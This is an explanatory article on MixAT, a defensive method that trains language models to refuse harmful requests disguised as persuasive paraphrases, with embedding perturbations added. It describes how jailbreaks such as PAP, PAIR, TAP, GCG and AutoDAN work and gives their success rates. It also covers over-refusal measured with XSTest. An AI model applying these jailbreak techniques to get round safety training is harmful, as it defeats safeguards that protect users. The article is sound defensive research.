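# MixAT: adversarial training of language models on paraphrased prompts with embedding perturbations

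## Jailbreaks and adversarial training before MixAT

MixAT, short for mixed adversarial training, is a fine-tuning method that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests even when they are disguised. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues at INSAIT in Bulgaria, ETH Zurich and ELTE in Budapest introduced it in May 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year. Training a model on real disguised requests takes a great deal of computation. Training it on numerical stand-ins for those requests takes much less, but the trained model still complies with many requests disguised in ordinary text. MixAT combines the two approaches in each training example. It rewrites a harmful request in persuasive language, shifts the numerical representation of the rewritten text to make a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to refuse the result.

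### Attacks made of text

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to give help it would normally refuse. Most jailbreaks are discrete attacks, meaning they consist of real text that anyone could type. They vary widely in how much the attacker must know about the target model and how much computing power it takes to find them.

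Paraphrasing takes the least compute of these attacks. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion strategies from social science, including logical appeal, expert endorsement and time pressure, and trained a language model to restate harmful requests using any one of them. The resulting persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) read like normal messages. Writing one takes a call to the paraphrasing model and no knowledge of the target. Given ten tries, the method got Llama-2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to give harmful answers to over 92% of requests.

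PAIR adds feedback. An attacker model writes a candidate prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model receives all of this before it tries again. PAIR needs only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send text and read replies. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel with at most three rounds each, so each request used at most 90 queries. Against the open model Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests, with about ten queries per success. A successful attack took 34 seconds on average, cost under three cents and needed no GPU. Against Llama-2, PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests.

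TAP turns PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the attacker builds on the best of the rest in the next round. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) report in *Tree of Attacks* that TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with 28.8 queries on average, against 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Branching matters most, since success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% when they allowed only one variation per round.

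GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), leaves the request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The algorithm proposes replacement tokens using gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the probability of a harmful answer. It then tries a batch of candidates and keeps the best. The finished string usually looks like gibberish. GCG needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, but some of its strings also work on models whose weights the attacker has never had. It is also slow. Chao and colleagues' runs used about 256,000 queries per request, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre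 GPU.

### Attacks made of numbers

A language model does not compute with words. Its first step replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that stands for that token inside the model. A continuous attack skips the text and changes these vectors directly. Write a prompt as tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and the embedding of token $v_i$ as $E(v_i)$. The attack feeds the model

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\; \dots,\; E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon,$$

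where $\delta_i$ is the shift added to token $i$ and $\epsilon$ is the largest shift allowed. The attacker picks a harmful answer, computes the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the shifts, takes a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats, pulling any shift that has grown too long back inside the limit. GCG has to test candidate tokens because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Here the gradient gives a usable direction at every step, so a handful of steps will do.

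The shifted vectors usually don't correspond to any text. A vocabulary has on the order of 100,000 tokens, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out, and these are scattered points in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, almost all of it empty. A small step away from a token's point therefore stays closer to that token than to any other, but it can still change the model's output substantially. Such an input can't be typed into a chat window. Only someone who runs the model and can write to its input layer can use it, so continuous attacks are a limited threat to hosted chatbots but a convenient tool for training.

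### Adversarial training and its loss

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it learns to handle them. The usual formulation comes from work on image classifiers, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and nests one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\,\max_{\hat{x}\in N(x)} L\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}),\, y\big)\right]$$

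Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $f_\theta$, $x$ for an input from the dataset $D$, $y$ for its correct output, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. $N(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use, $\hat{x}$ is one of them, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. The inner maximisation finds the altered input with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Adversarial training methods differ mainly in their choice of $N(x)$, which can contain paraphrases, requests with added strings, or inputs with slightly shifted embeddings.

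An image has one correct label, while a prompt has endlessly many acceptable and unacceptable answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore trained with a loss of three parts, which Dékány and colleagues write as

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_h}\big[\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})\big]}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_h}\big[\log P_\theta(y_s\mid\hat{x})\big]}_{\text{toward}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{utility}}$$

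$P_\theta(a \mid b)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $a$ to prompt $b$. $D_h$ holds harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a safe answer $y_s$, normally a short refusal. The attacked prompt $\hat{x}$ is the member of $N(x)$ that makes $\hat{y}$ most probable. $D_u$ holds ordinary prompts $x$ with good answers $y$. Training lowers $L$, so the away term makes the harmful answer less likely and the toward term makes the safe answer more likely. The utility term preserves ordinary answers, because without it a model can reach a low $L$ by refusing everything.

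The attack maximises the probability of one chosen harmful answer rather than the loss itself, as the image version does, so this is only loosely a min-max problem. The away term has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, added cut-offs that nearly switch off the away and toward terms once they are low enough. Mazeika and colleagues had used a different away term, $-\log(1-P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x}))$, which cannot fall below zero. Xhonneux and colleagues tried it with continuous attacks but could not get a model that was both robust and useful.

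### R2D2 and CAT

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues presented in 2024, uses GCG attacks for $N(x)$. Each attack takes 20 minutes, so they kept a pool of 180 attacked requests instead of starting a new attack for every training example. Each training step drew eight requests from the pool, improved each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trained on the results. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. Even with the pool, 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

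R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack used in its training. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains against PAIR and TAP were smaller, and Mazeika and colleagues suggested that general robustness might require training on several different kinds of attack. R2D2's training already took a lot of compute, which made adding more attacks unattractive.

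Xhonneux and colleagues developed continuous adversarial training (CAT) to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. CAT keeps the three-part loss but replaces the GCG strings with continuous perturbations to the embeddings of the plain harmful request, each found in ten gradient steps. The largest shift was between 5% and 10% of the average size of a token embedding. One training attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues give a ratio of 299 for whole training runs, but they assume 2,000 steps of R2D2 where Mazeika and colleagues report 500, so the ratio per attack is more reliable. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that the search for attacks still takes about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training,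 a method related to CAT that perturbs the model's hidden layers.

Protection against shifted vectors largely carried over to text. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and on 40% after R2D2. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma with a sister method of CAT but left out the attacks, its robustness did not improve, so the gains came from the attacks. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. This correlation is not decisive, because the p-value they give, 0.0075, corresponds to about four data points, all from variants of one model.

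PAIR still often succeeded against Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini after CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed, while chatting with their own models and with the R2D2 model, that refusals depended on phrasing. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same polite phrasing got it to answer a harmful request. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly blunt commands, and the models had partly learned to refuse blunt commands. Rewriting requests with 40 persuasion strategies should therefore also get past their refusals.

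### Why train on vectors that match no text?

CAT trains on points that no prompt can produce, so it is not obvious that it should protect against text attacks. There is also some evidence that attacks on a model's internal numbers exploit different weaknesses from attacks in text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested soft prompts, which are strings of freely optimised vectors placed before a request. Soft prompts that broke one model did not work on others with embeddings of the same size, whereas text jailbreaks often carry over. Soft prompts are much less restricted than CAT's small shifts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a continuous attack may find weaknesses specific to one model.

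Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer what they describe as the first theoretical explanation. They study a much simpler system, a linear transformer, which has the attention mechanism of a language model without its non-linear steps. Its "prompt" is a list of $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem followed by one unsolved case, and its task is to predict the missing number. During training, an adversary shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, a different adversary shifts the last $M$ examples themselves, before the embedding step, by up to $\rho$. Fu and Wang prove that the expected worst-case squared error $R$ of the trained model satisfies

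$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix (the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions), $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them, and $O(\cdot)$ hides constants. A stronger attack at test time, with larger $M$ or $\rho$, raises the bound. The training radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so for given singular values a larger radius lowers it. Shifts practised in the embedding space thus buy protection in the input space.

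Fu and Wang argue that the theorem's setting is close to that of a chat model, because language models also embed their tokens by a matrix multiplication and both kinds of training perturb those embeddings. But the settings differ considerably. The theorem concerns a model trained from a special starting point on a surrogate loss, an upper bound on the real one, with embeddings of no more dimensions than the inputs. The singular values also depend on training, so $\epsilon$ could change them too, and the $O(1)$ term does not shrink however large $\epsilon$ gets. Most important for MixAT, the test-time adversary also makes small continuous shifts. The theorem therefore gives a reason why robustness can pass through an embedding matrix, but it does not cover attacks that choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary or rewrite a whole request as an appeal to authority.

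Fu and Wang's experiments on real models only modestly support the theory. The bound is more favourable when the embedding matrix's singular values are neither very large nor very small, so they modified CAT to penalise the spread of those values and tested it on six models. On Llama-2-7B, the penalty cut GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6%. On Vicuna-7B, it raised PAIR's success rate from 7.8% to 16.0%, but the model's answers to ordinary requests became much better. On Llama-3.1-8B, these answers became clearly worse. Making the penalty stronger or weaker had little systematic effect, though one would expect it to matter if the singular values were the main factor.

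### Measuring robustness and needless refusals

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The requests in the MixAT experiments come from HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues' set of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only. HarmBench's scoring model counts an answer as harmful if the target model clearly attempts the task, even incompetently, so that a model isn't rated safe just because it lacks ability. Dékány and colleagues use the first 40 test requests that do not involve copyrighted text. Each request therefore accounts for 2.5 percentage points of ASR, and the difference between 5% and 10% is two requests.

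An attacker who fails with one method can try another. Dékány and colleagues therefore proposed the "at least one" attack success rate (ALO-ASR), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the tested attacks succeeds. If three attacks each succeed on a different 10% of the requests, each has an ASR of 10%, but the ALO-ASR is 30%. Adding attacks can raise the ALO-ASR but never lower it, so models can be compared fairly only if they faced the same attacks. The main MixAT results use the plain request, PAP, PAIR, TAP, GCG, a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

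A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0% on both measures. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for needless refusals with 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about killing weeds in a garden or stealing a car in a video game. It also includes 200 harmful requests for contrast. Dékány and colleagues use the 250 harmless requests and report the share that a model answers, so a higher score means fewer needless refusals.

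## How MixAT trains a model, and what each part adds on Zephyr-7B

MixAT keeps the three-part loss that CAT uses and changes $N(x)$, the set of altered requests from which the attacker may choose. Write $R(x)$ for the paraphrases of a harmful request $x$, and $B(0,\epsilon)$ for all embedding shifts of length at most $\epsilon$. In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues define the set as

$$N_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = R(x) + B(0,\epsilon) = \{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\},$$

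where $x'+\delta$ stands for the embeddings of the paraphrase $x'$ with the shift $\delta$ added. Every paraphrase sits at the centre of a small ball of shifted versions, and the attacker may use any point in any ball. The methods that MixAT competes with in the experiments below use simpler sets:

| Method | Set | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | $B(x,\epsilon)$ | one ball around the plain request |
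| PAP-AT | $R(x)$ | the paraphrases, without shifts |
| DualAT | $R(x)\cup B(x,\epsilon)$ | the paraphrases without shifts, and one ball around the plain request |
| MixAT | $R(x)+B(0,\epsilon)$ | a ball around every paraphrase |

DualAT trains on the same two kinds of attack as MixAT, paraphrased prompts and embedding perturbations, but never applies a perturbation to a paraphrase. Comparing the two methods shows whether combining the attacks matters or whether training on both separately is enough.

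In practice, MixAT also trains on shifted versions of the plain request, by default in half of the batches, although the formula leaves them out. The full set is therefore $(R(x)\cup\{x\})+B(0,\epsilon)$, which includes everything in DualAT's set.

CAT could not reach the paraphrases just by allowing larger shifts. A paraphrase usually has more tokens than the original request, and so more embedding vectors, but a shift can only change the vectors already there.

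### One training batch

The training data contain the same 100 harmful requests that Xhonneux and colleagues used for CAT, with 1,188 harmful answers between them. The ordinary data are 8,476 samples from UltraChat200k, a public collection of chat conversations. One batch goes as follows:

1. The training program draws 64 examples, about seven ordinary ones for every harmful one, so a batch has around eight harmful requests.
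2. It chooses at random which form the harmful requests take. With probability $\alpha$ it uses paraphrases, which draw at random on PAP's 40 persuasion strategies. With probability $1-\alpha$ it uses the plain requests. The default is $\alpha = 0.5$.
3. It computes a continuous attack on each harmful request, in ten gradient steps and with a limit of $\epsilon = 0.075$. If MixAT keeps CAT's convention, that is 7.5% of the average size of an embedding.
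4. It computes the three-part loss. The safe answer is always the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that", and the UltraChat samples supply the utility term.
5. It updates the model's LoRA adapter. The shifts in the next batch then target the updated model.

A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights. For each weight matrix $W_0$ it is applied to, training adjusts two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W_0$ fixed, and the model computes with $W_0 + AB$. INSAIT's *Mistral-7B-MixAT*, one of the released models, is a 671 MB adapter file, while a full model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight. MixAT stores the fixed weights at 4 bits each during training to save memory. This compression seems to help robustness a little, since the ALO-ASR was 15% with it and 22.5% when Dékány and colleagues trained and tested Zephyr-7B without it.

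MixAT training runs for two epochs (passes through the data), or about 300 updates. The standard CAT recipe runs for five epochs and 760 updates, so the ablations below use a two-epoch CAT run as their baseline.

In step 3, MixAT searches each ball for the worst shift, but it only samples paraphrases from $R(x)$, so a paraphrase the model already refuses is as likely to come up as one it answers. Not searching for the worst paraphrase is a good part of why MixAT takes so little compute. A separate language model writes the paraphrases for less than a dollar per training run.

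The code behind these experiments also had a bug, inherited from the CAT code. It failed to switch off the gradients of the model's weights during the attack, so gradients from the attack could leak into the weight updates. The CAT developers told Dékány and colleagues about the bug around the time of publication. The published results for both CAT and MixAT come from the faulty code, but Dékány and colleagues found no significant difference in performance after fixing it.

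### The argument from coverage

Dékány and colleagues argue that shifted paraphrases cover more of the space of possible attacks than either paraphrases or shifts alone. CAT starts its search from a blunt request that the model may already refuse, while MixAT starts from a jailbreak prompt and searches around it with gradient steps, which take little compute.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two sources of error in adversarial training. The training prompts may poorly represent what people could write, and the search around each prompt may miss the worst perturbation. They argue that standard methods handle the second error well but neglect the first, which is why a model can resist an optimised attack string and still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense. MixAT uses paraphrases to address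 the first error and embedding perturbations to address the second. However, its forty persuasion strategies are still a narrow sample of natural language, and they don't include translation or changes of tense.

To support their argument, Dékány and colleagues measured how similar different attacks on the same request are. They used three forms of one harmful request (plain, with a GCG string, and as a PAP paraphrase), each with and without a continuous attack, which gave six versions. They turned each version into a single vector with a text-encoding model built on Llama3, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

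The shifted paraphrase was the least similar to the plain request, at 0.79. The paraphrase without a shift was at 0.80, so nearly all of the difference came from paraphrasing. The shift had a larger effect on how similar the attacks were to each other. It raised the paraphrase's similarity to the GCG version from 0.79 to 0.84, and to the shifted plain request from 0.75 to 0.83. Perhaps different attacks move a prompt in a partly shared direction, which would help explain why training on shifted paraphrases also protects against GCG.

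Six versions of one request are weak evidence, though, and distance from the plain request doesn't measure coverage. Shifts can also go too far. When Dékány and colleagues added a shift to another paraphrase of the same request, Llama3 repeated a few words over and over instead of giving a harmful answer. The ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, are much better evidence.

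### Paraphrases and shifts, apart and together

Most of the ablations use Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that complies with 85% of the harmful test requests even when they are undisguised. Dékány and colleagues trained it with MixAT and with DualAT at different values of $\alpha$, the share of batches that use paraphrases. Each row of the table shows one training run per method, tested on 40 harmful requests. "Direct requests" gives the share of undisguised harmful requests that the MixAT model answered.

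| $\alpha$ | ALO-ASR, MixAT (%) | ALO-ASR, DualAT (%) | XSTest, MixAT | XSTest, DualAT | Direct requests, MixAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (short CAT) | 75.0 | 75.0 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 57.6 | 51.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 20.0 | 72.5 | 52.4 | 48.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 65.0 | 41.2 | 62.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 59.2 | 51.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 74.0 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
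| 0.6 | 5.0 | 27.5 | 45.6 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 49.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 86.4 | 60.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 (DualAT = PAP-AT) | 12.5 | 77.5 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 7.5 |

The bottom row shows the effect of the shifts alone. At $\alpha = 1$, MixAT and PAP-AT both train only on paraphrases and differ only in that MixAT shifts them. The shifts cut the ALO-ASR from 77.5% to 12.5%, or from 31 of the 40 requests to 5. They hardly changed needless refusals, with XSTest scores of 94.0 and 93.6. The PAP-AT model had learned to refuse persuasive paraphrases but little else. GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests and human-written jailbreaks on 57.5%. With shifts, those figures fell to 2.5% and 10%.

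The top rows isolate the effect of the paraphrases. Training with shifts around plain requests leaves an ALO-ASR of 75%. Using paraphrases in just a tenth of the batches, with shifts on top, lowers it to 22.5%. Training with only paraphrases or only shifts leaves about three quarters of the requests open to at least one attack, while every MixAT run that used both left fewer than a quarter open.

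DualAT also uses both but does worse. MixAT had the lower ALO-ASR at eight of the nine intermediate values of $\alpha$, all except 0.7, and averaged 13.9% across the nine, compared with 37.8% for DualAT. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 4% of the time, and that calculation ignores the size of the gaps. The gap is only three requests at the default $\alpha = 0.5$, but more than twenty at 0.2 and 0.3.

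With few paraphrases, DualAT remains vulnerable to attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR, which succeeded on 60% of requests at $\alpha = 0.2$. With few shifts, it becomes vulnerable to GCG, which succeeded on 30% at $\alpha = 0.9$. Across all ten MixAT runs, PAIR's success rate never exceeded 2.5% and GCG's never exceeded 15%.

MixAT's extra computation probably doesn't explain its advantage over DualAT. MixAT runs ten gradient steps in every batch, while DualAT skips them whenever it uses paraphrases. But at $\alpha = 0.1$, DualAT computes shifts in 90% of its batches, so the two methods do almost the same amount of computation, and DualAT's ALO-ASR is still more than twice MixAT's.

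### Is half and half the right mix?

The case for $\alpha = 0.5$ is much weaker than the case for combining the attacks. Dékány and colleagues chose it to balance direct and paraphrased requests, and describe 0.5 and 0.9 as two local optima for robustness. But in their table, the ALO-ASR at 0.5 is 15%, higher than at either neighbouring value, and the lowest is 5%, at 0.6. These differences mean little, since repeated attacks on the same $\alpha = 0.5$ model gave results from 12.5% to 17.5%. All values from 0.3 upwards may be about equally robust.

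When $\alpha = 1$, the model never trains on a plain harmful request. Its ALO-ASR was slightly lower than the default's, and it answered 93.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 74.0% for the default. Both results come from a single run, and XSTest scores vary a lot between runs. Three runs at $\alpha = 0.5$ with different random seeds scored between 62.8% and 88.4%, though all three were below 93.6%.

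The difference may arise because XSTest's questions are short and blunt, like the plain harmful requests in the training data, so a model trained on those requests may learn to refuse harmless questions too. A model trained only on long persuasive paraphrases would be less likely to do so. PAP-AT, which also never uses plain requests, scored 94.0. However, the pattern isn't consistent, since MixAT scored 86.4 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and only 53.6 at 0.9.

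Setting $\alpha = 1$ probably makes the model worse at refusing undisguised harmful requests. It answered three of 40 (7.5%), compared with none at $\alpha = 0.5$. Dékány and colleagues attribute this to the lack of plain harmful requests in training. Three is few, but exploiting this weakness takes no skill, so a developer would probably care about it more than about an equally frequent failure under GCG. Only repeated runs at several values of $\alpha$ could show whether a small share of plain requests fixes the problem without bringing back the needless refusals.

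### Stale attacks, search settings and weighting

MixAT recomputes its shifts in every batch, so the attacks adapt to the model as it learns. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all attacks once, on the untrained base model, and reused them throughout training, the ALO-ASR rose from 15% to 25%. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 12.5%, which is the model's score without the direct requests and human-written jailbreaks.) The paraphrases come from a separate model in either case, so mainly the shifts become outdated when attacks are reused.

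On Zephyr-7B this is a difference of four requests, and another ablation shows that the result of a single run can easily change by that much. Doubling the number of gradient steps and halving their size should leave the attack about as strong, but it raised the ALO-ASR to 32.5%. Dékány and colleagues don't explain why. Halving the number of steps and doubling their size gave 20%. Halving or doubling $\epsilon$, and scaling the step size to match, gave 12.5% both times. The evidence for fresh attacks is stronger on Llama3-8B, where reusing old ones raised the ALO-ASR from 25% to 55%.

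Another group has experimented with the loss. MixAT gives every attacked example in a batch the same weight. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaced the plain average with

$$\lambda\epsilon' + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the sum of the away and toward terms for one example, $\epsilon'$ limits how unequal the weights may become, and $\kappa$ is a small constant for numerical stability. The exponential makes examples with a high loss count for more, so training concentrates on the attacks that the model handles worst. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the stronger the effect, and the training program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes.

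On Zephyr-7B, Zhang and colleagues report an average ASR of 1.25% for ordinary MixAT over four kinds of attack, or two successes in 160 attempts, which left almost no room for the new weighting to improve. With the new weighting, the ASR was zero. Their two CAT models averaged 5% and 7.5%. These results are useful support for MixAT from outside the original group, but the four attacks were direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. Zhang and colleagues did not include PAP, PAIR and TAP, the attacks where training on paraphrases should help most.

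### Adding GCG strings

MixAT can start from any discrete attack, so Dékány and colleagues also tried GCG. Replacing the paraphrases with GCG strings gave an ALO-ASR of 70%, the same as the released CAT model. Against the resulting model, GCG succeeded on only 2.5% of requests, but PAIR succeeded on 50%. Training on embedding perturbations around requests that end in gibberish evidently does little to protect a model against persuasive rewriting, which Dékány and colleagues attribute to the low diversity of GCG strings.

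In MixAT+GCG, 10% of the attacked samples start from GCG attacks, 45% from paraphrases and 45% from plain requests, all with embedding perturbations added. To save compute, GCG runs for 100 steps in training instead of the 500 used in testing, but training still takes several times as long as with ordinary MixAT. On Zephyr-7B, adding GCG lowered the ALO-ASR from 15% to 7.5% and GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5%. It also lowered the XSTest score from 74.0 to 56.4.

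These gains in robustness are smaller than they look, because ordinary MixAT at $\alpha = 0.6$ reached an ALO-ASR of 5% and a GCG success rate of 2.5% without training on any GCG strings. Generating the strings once, before training, gave an ALO-ASR of 15% on Zephyr-7B, no better than ordinary MixAT. The benefit is clearer on Llama3-8B, where GCG is ordinary MixAT's main weakness. Training on GCG strings cut GCG's success rate there from 22.5% to 2.5%, whether the strings were generated before or during training.

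## Results on six models: robustness, lost helpfulness and training cost

Dékány and colleagues made most of their design choices on Zephyr-7B. A method tuned on one model may do worse on others, so in *MIXAT* they trained five more open chat models: Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba, and Mistral-7B from Mistral AI. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

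### The test

Each model is tested on the same 40 HarmBench requests as in the ablations, both as plain text and under the six attacks. For each request, PAP uses ten persuasion strategies, PAIR runs 20 conversations of three rounds each, and GCG runs for 500 steps with 512 candidate strings per step. Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, generates the prompts for PAP, PAIR and TAP. HarmBench's scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, classifies the answers as harmful or not.

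MixAT trains on PAP paraphrases, so the PAP results mostly measure how well a model has learned its training material. The other attacks better test whether the training generalises, although PAIR and TAP also rewrite requests in fluent language, so their prompts are fairly similar to the training material.

On Zephyr-7B trained with MixAT, PAP, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN failed on all 40 requests, as did asking directly. GCG got harmful answers to five requests (12.5%) and human-written jailbreaks to two (5%). The ALO-ASR is 15%, or six different requests, so both attacks must have succeeded on one of them. The paper's text and tables disagree on the 15% figure. Where they disagree, the tables are more reliable because they list the result of every attack.

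### Robustness by model and attack

The table gives success rates in per cent for the original models, for CAT models that Dékány and colleagues trained with the public CAT code, and for MixAT.

| Model | ALO-ASR, original | ALO-ASR, CAT | ALO-ASR, MixAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, MixAT | GCG, CAT | GCG, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100.0 | 67.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
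| Llama3-8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 | 70.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 72.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 95.0 | 52.5 | 80.0 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100.0 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

MixAT has a much lower ALO-ASR than CAT on all six models, and nearly all the improvement is against attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR. On average, PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests after CAT and 8% after MixAT. CAT hardly helped against PAIR on the two Llama models. On Llama3-8B, PAIR's success rate was 67.5% before CAT and 70% after.

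CAT and MixAT are about equally robust to GCG, which has an average success rate of 16% against CAT and 15% against MixAT. On Llama3-8B, however, GCG succeeded on nine requests after MixAT and only three after CAT. This may be because GCG adds its string to the plain request, and MixAT trains on plain requests in only about 150 batches, compared with 760 for CAT. But the Zephyr-7B ablations don't fit this explanation well, because the MixAT run that never used plain requests had one of the lowest GCG success rates.

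The R2D2 version of Zephyr-7B, which was trained on GCG attacks, resisted GCG on all 40 requests. But PAP succeeded on 65% of requests and human-written jailbreaks on 45%. At least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests (the ALO-ASR). MixAT did better than R2D2 on every attack except GCG.

In the abstract of *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues report an ALO-ASR below 20% for their method. Ordinary MixAT exceeds 20% on Llama3-8B (25%) and Mistral-7B (52.5%). MixAT+GCG reaches 15% on Llama3-8B, so the claim holds for the four models in the main results if either variant counts. Mistral-7B appears only in the appendix, which has no MixAT+GCG run for it.

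Dékány and colleagues don't explain the poor result on Mistral-7B. The original model has weak safety training and complied with 80% of the plain requests, but that can't be the reason, because Zephyr-7B complied with 85% and still became far more robust. The architecture can't be the reason either, because Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model. The settings were chosen on Zephyr-7B and may suit Mistral-7B badly, or the single training run may have been unlucky.

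### Attacks outside the main test

Dékány and colleagues also tried four other attacks, each on one or two models. BEAST is a faster way of finding strings to append to a request. I-FSJ places invented examples of compliance before the request, QueryAttack rewrites the request as a structured query that resembles code, and ArtPrompt hides key words in pictures made of text characters. Only I-FSJ succeeded against MixAT, with a success rate of 8% on Llama3-8B.

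These results extend the evidence for MixAT's robustness to quite different kinds of attack, but they give little reason to prefer it to CAT. BEAST and I-FSJ never succeeded against the CAT models, and QueryAttack and ArtPrompt succeeded on at most 2% of requests. CAT did better than MixAT against I-FSJ.

Another experiment tested whether GCG attacks made for one model work on another, since an attacker without access to a model's weights would have to use GCG this way. Strings made for the original Zephyr-7B or its CAT version never worked on the MixAT version. Strings made for three variants of Zephyr-7B also failed on the MixAT version of Llama3-8B, although GCG aimed directly at that model succeeded on 22.5% of requests. MixAT's main weakness therefore seems hard to exploit without the model's weights, but an attacker with a model more similar to the target might do better.

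### What the models lose

Dékány and colleagues measured helpfulness in several ways, and the results differ a great deal. Scores barely changed on the multiple-choice tests, which were MMLU, covering school and university subjects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. No score on any of the six models fell by more than 2.1 points, and most ARC scores rose slightly. The main tests left out the chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's answer. This could have hidden a loss, since a model might behave differently in its chat format. But in repeat tests with the template, the MixAT versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama3-8B scored higher than the originals.

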